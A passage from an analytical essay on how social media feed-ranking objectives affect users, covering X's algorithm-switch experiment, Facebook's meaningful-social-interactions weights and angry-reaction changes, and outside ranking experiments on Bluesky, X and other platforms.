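| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 (P = 0.15) |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 (P = 0.99) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 (P = 0.77) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 (P = 0.45) |
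| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 (P = 0.82) | 0.00 (P = 0.88) |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views to the right, and switching it off didn't move them back. A small sample doesn't explain the second result, because the switching-off group was three times as large as the switching-on group. The P value for switching off implies a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 for all attitudes combined, which rules out a reversal of 0.12.

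Neither switch changed affective polarization, which matches the Facebook and Instagram result. The lack of change is compatible with the shifts in opinion, because people can become more sceptical of Ukraine's government without coming to dislike the other party's supporters more. Those shifts seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample is too small to compare the parties reliably.

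The pattern is easier to see in the raw averages for the four groups.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative view of Zelensky | 33% | 41% | 41% | 40% |
| Republican issues among top priorities | 38% | 43% | 43% | 44% |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 20% | 25% | 23% | 22% |

The people who stayed on the chronological feed answered differently from the other groups. After seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, people who had switched to it gave much the same answers as its long-term users. People who had just switched away from it also still answered much like the long-term users.

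### Why switching off might not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. Conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points (about 20%) more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while liberal posts were 1 point more likely. The algorithmic feed also showed 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organizations. The shift towards conservative content appeared in Democrats' feeds as well as Republicans' and independents'.

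People who switched the algorithm on began to follow some of the accounts it showed them. They were 3.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed chronological to follow a conservative account (0.5 to 7.0), and the largest change was in follows of conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed. Someone who leaves the algorithmic feed therefore still follows the accounts it introduced and sees their posts in the chronological feed.

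The researchers could check part of this directly, because the extension also recorded the chronological feeds of people assigned to the algorithmic one. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) in those feeds than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout, an increase of 60%. Within seven weeks, the ranker had shaped the chronological feed used to judge it, a possibility raised in the previous section.

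Gauthier and colleagues did not randomize which feed people started on, which weakens the comparison between the two starting groups. They randomized who switched within each group, so each of the two effects is a proper experimental result, but the contrast between them compares different kinds of people. Those who started on the chronological feed had actively chosen it. They were more likely to have a degree (63% against 56%), used X more often and relied on it more for hard news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other. They acknowledge that reweighting can't correct for traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, which might lead people both to avoid the algorithm and to react more strongly to it.

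The algorithmic feed was X's default, so many of the chronological users had presumably seen it before opting out, which makes it hard to treat this as a first exposure. If exposure has a lasting effect, it should already have affected them. The first-exposure explanation can still hold if the algorithm was promoting different accounts by 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company, or if the earlier effect had faded. But a fading effect would also mean that seven weeks was too short to judge what switching off the algorithm does.

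The account-following explanation does fit an earlier experiment, which paid people to deactivate Facebook in 2018 and found that this reduced political polarization. Deactivation removed the accounts people followed as well as the ranking. It also removed everything else on Facebook, so the experiment is only loosely comparable.

Even with these doubts, the X result changes how to interpret the null result from Facebook and Instagram. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off tests whether its effects disappear quickly. If the algorithm has already changed what people believe or whom they follow, the experiment will find no effect. The null result still isn't evidence of harm, because Meta's platforms may have had no such effect. Testing this would require switching ranking on for people who had been using those platforms without it.

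### What the switch removes

In the previous section's notation, these experiments estimate H(π̂) − H(π₀), the full difference between the deployed feed and the baseline. On X, that difference also includes the effect of recommending posts from accounts the user didn't follow.

The extra conservative content on X could therefore have several causes. Conservative posts might draw more replies, which the weights published in 2023 rewarded heavily. The model might have overestimated how much people would engage with such posts. The search for posts from unfollowed accounts might have supplied more conservative posts before scoring, or someone at X might have written a rule that favoured them. The experiment would give the same result in all four cases, but each would need a different remedy.

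The content data do little to answer this question. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 508% more comments, 480% more likes and 408% more reposts than those in the chronological feed. Comments stand out less than one might expect, given that a reply was worth 27 likes in the published weights. But these are total counts from all users, and popular posts get more of every kind of engagement, so we can't infer from them what the ranker predicted for one person or how it weighted the prediction.

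If X had also offered a tab that ranked posts only from followed accounts, researchers could have compared it with the chronological tab to measure the effect of ranking, and with "For you" to measure the effect of adding strangers' posts. They would still have needed access to X's system to separate the effect of the weights from that of the predictions.

Facebook's ranked feed combined two parts that worked against each other, a system for raising engagement and measures against misinformation. The chronological feed dropped both, which may be why untrustworthy posts became more common while uncivil ones became rarer. If so, the rise in untrustworthy posts reflects the loss of Meta's safeguards and is very little evidence about whether optimizing for engagement spreads misinformation.

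Neither experiment removed the ranker's influence on everyone else. The 23,000 Facebook participants were about one in 9,000 of the platform's adult American users. Their friends still had ranked feeds and shared what they found there, which Iyer lists as one possible reason for the null result. Politicians and publishers also kept writing for an audience with ranked feeds. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* points out that the Meta study, which changed the feeds of only a small group of readers, would not detect an effect of ranking on what people post.

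*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) goes further and argues that randomized trials suit outcomes that are independent from person to person, but are a poor way to establish the causes of society-wide outcomes such as polarization. That seems right for claims about society, but it doesn't weaken the results for individuals. A study that can't rule out a large collective effect also isn't evidence that one exists.

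### Chronological order as a baseline

A chronological feed is also a ranking. It puts the newest posts first, which favours accounts that post most often. If a user follows a news outlet that posts 50 times a day and a friend who posts once, chronological order gives the outlet 50 times the friend's space. A ranker that shows ten of the outlet's posts for each of the friend's demotes the outlet compared with chronological order, but promotes it compared with a feed that gives every account equal space.

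On X, news organizations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, which Gauthier and colleagues describe as the algorithm demoting news. But part of the gap probably arises because news outlets tend to publish all day and chronological order favors frequent posters. The same may be true of the additional political posts in Facebook's chronological feed.

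Pisani and colleagues express this advantage as a formula in their simulation of Italian Twitter. An account that posts A times in a month gets visibility in proportion to A^γ, before any adjustment for the user's tastes. In a chronological feed, γ = 1, so an account that posts 50 times as often is 50 times as visible. When they fitted the model to real data from 2018 to 2022, γ was below 1 throughout, so Twitter's feed gave frequent posters less of an advantage than a chronological feed would have. If γ were 0.5, for example, posting 50 times as often would bring only about seven times the visibility.

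Pisani and colleagues then simulated the field experiments' switch for all users at once. Each user saw posts only from politicians and news outlets they had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how often those accounts posted. On average, users retweeted 1.5 fewer posts a month, although in about a third of simulations they retweeted more. They also spread their retweets more evenly across accounts. The change was equivalent to adding about one account to those that held a user's attention, out of the 75 to 90 in each month's data.

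The audiences of different accounts also overlapped more. The study measures this with modularity, a score that is high when a network splits into groups with little in common. Full adoption of the chronological feed lowered modularity by 0.11. The score fell in every simulation with full adoption and in 86% of simulations where only a tenth of users switched. Neither field experiment could have found such an effect, because both measured individuals and switched too few people to reorganize anyone's audience.

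This result concerns who shares an audience with whom, and people's feelings about their opponents may not have changed. It also depends on a model of Twitter that tracks real changes in modularity only moderately well (a correlation of 0.61 across 55 months). The simulated recommender shows people what similar users retweeted and has no separate engagement objective, so the simulation can compare ranking with no ranking but can't separate the effect of a firm's goal from the effect of what a system learned.

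The simulation also leaves out the process that seems to have mattered most on X, in which a recommender introduces users to new accounts that they then keep engaging with. Simulated users retweet only accounts they have retweeted before. Their posting habits are fixed too, although moving everyone to chronological order would give publishers a strong reason to post more often.

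## What happened when platforms changed their own objectives?

A company that runs a feed can change its ranking weights without changing its predictive models, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the objective than replacing the whole feed does. Facebook did this several times between 2018 and 2020, and X did it in 2026. Outsiders had no control over these changes, and most of what the public knows about Facebook's changes comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, gave to the US Congress in 2021.

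### Meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave the company's product managers a new goal. They had been trying to show each user relevant posts, and now they were to get friends and relatives interacting more. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, described the aim as a feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". Zuckerberg cited research finding that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and warned that time spent on Facebook would probably fall.

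Facebook also had a commercial reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz, describes memos about a fall in comments, likes and reshares during 2017 and a longer decline in original posts. Staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site. Teams studied the problem and suspected that professional video was crowding out personal posts, but a data scientist later wrote that they "never really figured out why metrics declined".

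The company turned the new goal into a number, also called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. A like earned a post 1 point, and an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned 5. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* reports 15 points for a comment and 30 for a comment with a photo, video or link, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30 for a "significant" comment. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

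Seven ordinary comments were therefore worth slightly more than 100 likes, whether the comments were friendly or hostile. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post listing things that white people are "guilty of saying". It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. At 15 points each, before multipliers, those comments were worth as much as 240,000 likes. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care struggled to reach readers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

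BuzzFeed's list got 16,000 comments, so even a model that predicted comments perfectly would have promoted it. One post is weak evidence, but it clearly illustrates harm that comes from the objective.

Facebook also used MSI to judge its own work, including whether to release a change. The 2018 overhaul therefore changed the objective and a launch metric at the same time. Staff then began choosing new models partly by how much MSI they produced, so the learned part of the system probably soon changed too.

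### What followed

The overhaul mostly worked by Facebook's own business measures. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell as Zuckerberg had predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to one memo, content from close connections was more trustworthy than content from distant acquaintances, and users found it more meaningful.

The evidence that users felt better is thin. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects public and leaked results, following a workshop with staff from seven platforms. In one 2018 test, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. In another, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and those kept on the old one for six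 months. Facebook also surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many thought their feeds had got worse.

These results may all be right. If publishers respond to new weights by writing angrier posts, the holdout group sees those posts too, so this comparison misses that effect, as the chronological-feed experiments did.

Facebook's researchers believed publishers and political parties were responding in this way. In an April 2019 report, two of them wrote that one Polish party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from half to 80%, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that Polish parties described a "social civil war" online. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack opponents harshly but used what worked. The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had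 changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

Parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own conduct, and the 80% figure is one team's estimate. Publishers also had a grievance, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in six months and Breitbart's by 46%. But similar complaints from countries with very different politics are hard to explain by local events alone. A count of insults on Spanish political pages rose by 43%, but this is less persuasive because the rise came in the 15 months after the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, which could easily account for it.

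Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, studied the 2018 overhaul from outside the company. They gathered posts from a sample of the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, then used the trend before 2018 to forecast what would have happened without the overhaul. The political share of posts was 15.5% above the forecast in the first year and 22.1% above it by the fourth, but the number of political posts hardly differed from the forecast.

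Zaman and colleagues conclude that Facebook had filtered non-political posts out of people's feeds, but this doesn't follow from their data, which cover what pages published rather than what feeds showed. If their estimates are right, total output was about 13% below the forecast in the first year, and the more likely explanation is that pages were publishing less non-political material. Publishers may have given up on the kind of post that Peretti said no longer reached anyone. The study also has no comparison group of users unaffected by the change, and its four-year window includes the 2020 election and the pandemic. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) is more cautious, leaving open whether the new weights caused the shifts in news engagement it found, because settling this would take more detailed data.

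Facebook's researchers had claimed that the new weights rewarded outrage, but the company's public defence mostly addressed a broader charge. Andy Stone, a spokesman, correctly told the Journal that a ranking change wasn't the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to answering the researchers when he said that people will exploit any optimization in some way and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations and argued that some proposed fixes would do more harm than good. The point about fixes is reasonable in general, but he didn't mention the 2018 overhaul.

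### The angry reaction

Facebook's emoji reactions provide a narrower test, because the company changed the reactions' weights in steps. The Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reconstructs these changes from Haugen's documents. The table gives each reaction's value in likes.

| Date | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
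| Early 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook gave "love" and "angry" the same weight until September 2020, though the Post's headline could suggest that it had singled out anger for a bonus. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticized the article for this. Facebook reasoned that a reaction takes more effort than a like and so signals a stronger impression. It also tended to set high weights on new features to get people to use them. Live video, for example, could count for up to 600 times its normal value, which helped several low-quality videos go viral quickly. Weights like these partly served to promote the company's products and were never careful estimates of what users valued.

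One Facebook employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. By 2019 the company's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on false or toxic posts about politics and health. Facebook planned to cut the value of the angry reaction worldwide that year but backed out at the last minute. A staff member recorded that managers were reluctant to treat some emotions as worth more than others, which wasn't a commercial reason.

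When Facebook finally set the angry weight to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence. Users' activity didn't change. Merrill and Oremus don't report how large the reductions were or how long the company measured them. Some of the improvement may have come from other changes Facebook made around the same time. It raised the weights of "love" and "sad" and stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed.

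It makes sense that activity held up. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, the angry clicks came to about 2.1 billion points, a thirtieth of what likes contributed. The angry weight made a large difference only to the few posts that enraged people, and those posts still earned points for every comment in the arguments beneath them.

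Cutting the weight also worked where Facebook's other safeguards had failed. The company could halve the score of a post it thought was harmful, but scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, while a few reached a billion, so a post could lose half its score and still be at the top of the feed.

Setting the weight on angry reactions to zero cannot by itself show whether the harm came from the weight or from bad predictions, because it also removes the effect of any prediction errors. If the model had wrongly predicted that false posts would draw angry reactions, the cut would have reduced misinformation just the same. The 2019 analysis helps separate the two explanations because it counted actual reactions, not predicted ones. It found that harmful posts did attract more anger, so a system with perfect predictions would also have promoted them. This makes the angry reaction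 one of the better-documented cases of a faulty objective, even without an effect size.

### The reshare term

Facebook's formula also included a term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if the system predicted that people would share it or comment on it as it passed along a chain of reshares. A post could therefore rank higher in one person's feed because of how other people were expected to respond to it. Internal researchers had found misinformation, toxicity and violent content to be "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

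In early tests, reducing this term for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those categories in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other kinds of posts. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

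That condition was very hard to meet because MSI counts comments and reshares, so a formula that stops rewarding them will tend to score worse on MSI, whether or not users or shareholders are worse off. Facebook was judging a fix to its objective by a metric with the same flaw. Monika Bickert, the company's head of global policy management, said that "we do not and we have not prioritized engagement over safety" (Fortune, 2021). Stepanov's memo is hard to reconcile with her statement, at least for posts outside politics and health.

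The limit to those two categories mattered because Facebook first had to detect which posts belonged to them. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal Facebook note, says the classifier for civic posts missed a lot of them in many of the countries that the company considered at risk of violence. The note proposes a one-month test in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, with 3% of users split across three changes and 1% as a control group. One change would remove the reshare term for all posts. Staff planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation as well as MSI and the number of sessions. The note is a plan, so it reports no results, and it gives no figures for the "proven effects on misinformation" it cites.

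It is also unclear whether Facebook deleted the term in 2020 or replaced it. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, indexes leaked documents, including a launch note titled "Replacing Downstream Impact for Civic and Health". If Facebook replaced the term, the fall in false content reflects both the removal and the replacement.

Cunningham and colleagues report a related 15-day test from 2020, in which Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users were likely to call them "worth your time" in a survey. Views of misinformation fell by 12%, which is a useful reduction but left most of those views in place.

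In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political content. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits. By then the company had faced heavy criticism over the Capitol riot that January, and its own surveys had found that users wanted less politics.

### X's boost for friends' replies

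In July 2026, X introduced a boost for replies to mutual follows. Nikita Bier said on social media that it cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, and his statement is the only evidence for this. X hasn't published the data, its definition of ragebait or the effect on how much people used the site.

The claimed reduction in ragebait is larger than the boost to friends' posts would suggest. The boost doesn't lower the score of a stranger's angry post, so at first it can only reduce ragebait by moving friends' posts above it. To remove nine-tenths of the ragebait, X would need enough friends' posts to fill nearly all the places it held. That seems possible for someone with hundreds of active mutual follows, but unlikely for someone who mostly follows politicians and journalists. A feedback loop could add to the effect, since people who see fewer infuriating posts write fewer angry replies, and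 the model then predicts fewer. X may also have changed other things in the same month.

The study that prompted Bier's statement can't be used to check it. 404 Media reported that the researchers recorded the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024, almost two years before the boost. Replies made up only 6.8% of those users' interactions. Repeating the study would show whether X's feed still favours posts that conflict with users' stated values.

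Facebook's history offers some support for the general idea. Its 2018 formula also factored in whether people were friends, and users found content from close connections more meaningful. The trouble came from large rewards for comments and reshares of public posts. X's boost is harder for a publisher to exploit because it applies only when both accounts follow each other. But accounts that want more reach could start following their followers back, and Bier's figure came too early to reflect that.

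### Does the harmful objective pay?

Facebook dropped the angry weight without losing activity, so that weight apparently brought the company little benefit. The same doesn't necessarily hold for engagement ranking as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement brings people back more often than chronological order does. When Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed, their time on the site had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

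The case for changing the objective is strongest where a company ran a test long enough for the result to reverse. Cunningham and colleagues report three such tests.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a test group | Posts seen rose by about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered after three months and was rising relative to a holdout group |
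| YouTube added watch time to clicks as a target in 2012 | Clicks fell | More users kept coming back |

Launch tests usually last one or two weeks. A company that relied on them would have removed the quality terms, kept the tabloid videos and stayed with clicks, even if nobody there wanted clickbait. It would have lost users with each decision.

These examples probably overstate how often improving quality benefits a platform. YouTube's results come from the company, which had reason to publicize its successes, and the workshop's organizers already believed that platforms used such signals too little. The Facebook test is more convincing because the company never meant to publish it. But the terms that mattered most in it targeted clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. These annoy the people who click on them, whereas a false story that readers enjoy may not drive anyone away.

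YouTube later supplemented watch time with viewer surveys. Watch time exposes a misleading thumbnail, because viewers soon leave, but it can't distinguish a video that people valued from one they regretted watching. YouTube asks some viewers what they thought of particular videos, trains a model to predict everyone else's answers, and uses those predictions in ranking. Such predictions can be weak; one platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this. The move to surveys shows that YouTube thought satisfaction worth pursuing, though we don't know whether the company benefited.

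A company might also gain by sending fewer notifications. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram sent fewer to very active users who would probably have seen the content anyway, while improving their experience overall. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later system that penalizes repetitive notifications. The system significantly reduced the daily number of notifications and raised the share that people clicked. But that share is a poor guide to profit, because it rises almost automatically when a company stops sending the notifications people were least likely to click, even if total visits fall.

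Short-term revenue can mislead as well. In *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin summarize an internal test in which Facebook switched some users to a chronological feed and its advertising revenue from them rose. The researcher attributed the increase to frustrated users scrolling past more advertisements. A company that cared only about that month's revenue would have turned off its ranking.

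### A bad proxy or a real conflict

Two different problems can lead a profit-seeking firm to run a harmful feed. Its metric may be a bad proxy for profit, in which case the firm gains by fixing it. Or the metric may track profit well, and the profitable feed may be bad for users. Write π_M for the policy that does best on the firm's metric, π_Π for the one that earns the most over the long run, and π_U for the one that serves users best. With H standing for harm, as before:

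H(π_M) − H(π_U) = [H(π_M) − H(π_Π)] + [H(π_Π) − H(π_U)]

The first bracket is the harm that disappears if the firm gets better at pursuing profit. The second is the harm that remains, and removing it costs the firm money. The first bracket can be negative. For example, if angry users return more often for years, a firm that replaced a crude click metric with an accurate measure of long-run profit would do more harm.

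Clickbait belongs mainly in the first bracket, since both Facebook and YouTube eventually did better with less of it. The angry weight probably does too, though unchanged activity over an unknown period is weaker evidence than a two-year test. The reshare term is harder to classify. Zuckerberg made its wider removal depend on the effect on MSI, so the memo shows that the company put its metric ahead of the fix. It doesn't show that the fix would have cost the company money in the long run, because a loss of MSI isn't necessarily a loss of profit.

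Autoplay is a better candidate for a real conflict between well-being and engagement. An internal researcher tried turning it off in the News Feed and thought that turning it off everywhere might be good for well-being but hard to carry out, because meaningful social interactions (MSI) and long sessions fell immediately. But the evidence covers only the immediate effect, and YouTube also saw an early loss when it demoted tabloid videos.

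One would most expect users' interests to conflict with profit in advertising, since it is how Facebook makes its money. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, studied a random group of users who had seen no advertisements in their feeds as part of a nine-year experiment. They estimated how much people valued Facebook by offering them real incentives to deactivate it. Across 53,083 users, they found no significant difference in that value between those with advertisements and those without. Several of the researchers work at Meta. The result suggests that the advertisements themselves do users little harm, but both groups used a platform built to hold attention for advertisers, so the comparison can't measure the harm from that design.

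Firms can also struggle to tell which problem they have. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms want to know which weights maximize long-term retention but have no agreed way to find out. Experiments have to be large and long, so a firm can try only a few combinations of weights. Past data are more plentiful but mix the effect of the weights with differences between users. A firm can therefore keep using a bad proxy for years even if it would profit from replacing it.

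Retention also doesn't measure harm to anyone other than the user. If a Polish party fills its page with attacks that its supporters enjoy, the supporters keep coming back and the damage falls on the country's politics. Measuring retention better would not give Facebook a reason to stop showing them the attacks. Advertisers, regulators and bad publicity can turn some of that damage into a cost for the company, and they may have contributed to its 2021 decision to put less weight on comments and shares of political posts.

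## What happened when outside researchers changed the ranking?

Outside researchers can't change the weights on X or Facebook, but they can build a complete feed on a platform that allows it, or write a browser extension that reorders a platform's own feed before it reaches the screen. Both methods have produced measurable effects, most of them small.

### Three feeds built from scratch

Bluesky is a social network much like Twitter, but anyone can write a ranking algorithm for it and offer the resulting feed to users. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) built three such feeds for the experiment in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. They recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky and randomly assigned each to one of the feeds for eight weeks around the November 2024 US presidential election.

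The first feed was chronological. The second, the engagement feed, started with the posts that had drawn the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and week, then picked those most similar to posts the participant had liked. The third, called "diversified extremity", ranked posts the same way, except that it penalized political posts that a classifier rated as toxic or that came from "superposters" (accounts that had posted more than five times in 24 hours), and favoured political posts rated as constructive.

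In a pilot, the algorithm adjusted mildly for tone. It multiplied the logarithm of a post's likes by 0.965 if the post was purely toxic and by 1.02 if it was purely constructive. A purely toxic post with 1,000 likes would tie with a purely constructive one with about 690.

Northwestern IPR's *A Detox for Social Media* reports that moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common in the engagement feed than in the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more common after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the post-election increase in political posts at 57.3%, so the 80% probably refers to outrage.

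This comparison changes the pool of posts as well as their order. The chronological feed sampled posts from all of Bluesky, while the other two drew on popular posts. Popularity seems to matter more than personal taste here. At its peak, the toxic share was 15.8% among posts from outside a participant's network and 10.0% among posts from inside it. But no group had only one of these sources switched off, so the experiment didn't test their effects separately.

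The comparison between the engagement and diversified feeds is cleaner, because both used the same pool and the same estimates of what people would engage with. The diversified feed showed fewer toxic, political and morally charged posts. Brady told Kellogg Insight that "we're not making any kind of top-down decision about content itself", but the formula penalizes toxicity directly. In the published peer-review file for Brady and colleagues' paper, a referee objected that measuring what the feeds showed sounded "almost like a manipulation check", a test of whether the ranker worked. The researchers replied that moralized posts, such as calls to collective action, needn't be toxic. In the next round, the referee still thought that an algorithm designed to reduce toxicity would reduce related content "almost mechanically". The researchers' reply defends the findings on moral content, but the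 fall in toxic posts mainly confirms that the ranker worked.

The diversified feed also showed slightly less constructive content than the engagement feed, although its formula rewarded such content. Brady and colleagues found two reasons. Superposters wrote more constructive posts than other people, as well as more toxic ones, so penalizing them removed both. About 10% of "constructive" posts also expressed outrage, and the engagement feed amplified outrage. A system can therefore fail to deliver something its objective rewards because one term in the formula works against another, even if the system hasn't learned a wrong goal.

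### What people believed about others

Before the election, the engagement feed made people slightly more accurate about how much toxic content others post, even though it showed them more toxic posts. The researchers had expected it to make people overestimate the amount. According to the paper's supplement, people with the engagement feed overestimated the share of toxic political posts on Bluesky by about 29 percentage points, and people with the chronological feed by about 33. The difference disappeared after the election.

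Kellogg Insight and Northwestern IPR both report that the engagement feed made people worse at judging social norms. That description fits two other results better. People with the engagement feed overestimated the hostility between the parties. They also underestimated how acceptable others found toxic posts, and their estimates were about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale than those of people with the chronological feed. Brady suggests that users see toxic posts start fights and conclude that their network disapproves.

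The feeds didn't make people's opinions on abortion, immigration, gun control or three other issues detectably more or less extreme. The researchers had originally planned to make partisan animosity a main outcome. Referees objected that about 530 people per feed were too few, since a study of 17,635 people had found effects of only 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers then made people's perception of animosity a main outcome instead, and treated people's own animosity as exploratory. One referee noted that people with the chronological feed felt less animosity.

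People said they enjoyed Bluesky more with the diversified feed than with the engagement feed, but neither Kellogg Insight nor Northwestern IPR reports how much more.

### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a study *Science* later published, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues measured people's own feelings about the other party. The researchers worked independently of X, according to Beckwith's summary for the journal's publisher. Their browser extension intercepted the "For You" feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants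 saw during the first three days, when the extension changed nothing.

For the next seven days, the researchers ran two experiments at the same time. In the first, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen group. In the second, with another 529 people, it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. The table compares each group with its own control group. Feelings are in points on a 100-point scale, and brackets show 95% intervals for the main result.

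| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth, when asked in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, when asked in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, when asked in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Each result for warmth after the experiment is modest evidence alone, because both intervals come close to zero. Together they are more convincing, because opposite changes to the feed moved feelings in opposite directions. Participants are unlikely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because 74% noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X. The changes in anger and sadness had faded by the final survey.

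If feelings responded in proportion to exposure, removing 91% of hostile posts would have had about four times the effect of adding 23%, but the estimated effects are nearly equal. The intervals are wide enough that the similarity could be due to chance. Alternatively, the first few hostile posts may matter most, in which case a platform would have to remove nearly all of them to get much benefit.

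### Five rankers on three platforms

A week is too short to tell whether such effects last. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment that ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 people. A browser extension changed people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. It took the top 30 to 50 items each platform had chosen, and one of five rankers then reordered, removed or added posts. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking. Three of the rankers came from a competition among researchers, and the organizers chose the other two. Two of the five rankers have "bridging" in their names, which refers to content that helps people get along across a political divide.

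| Ranker | What it did | Polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on groups and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones where liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
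| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible outlets on topics that matched the user's interests | −0.044 |

Averaged over all five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1-point change in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, although that figure covers only warmth towards the other party.

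The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team openly reports its weaker results in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. Reported user experience got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, possibly because the team hadn't tested the rankers on users first or because news about the other party is depressing. Well-being, news knowledge and support for partisan violence didn't detectably change. Questions inside the feed detected no effects, although Piccardi and colleagues had found their clearest effects there.

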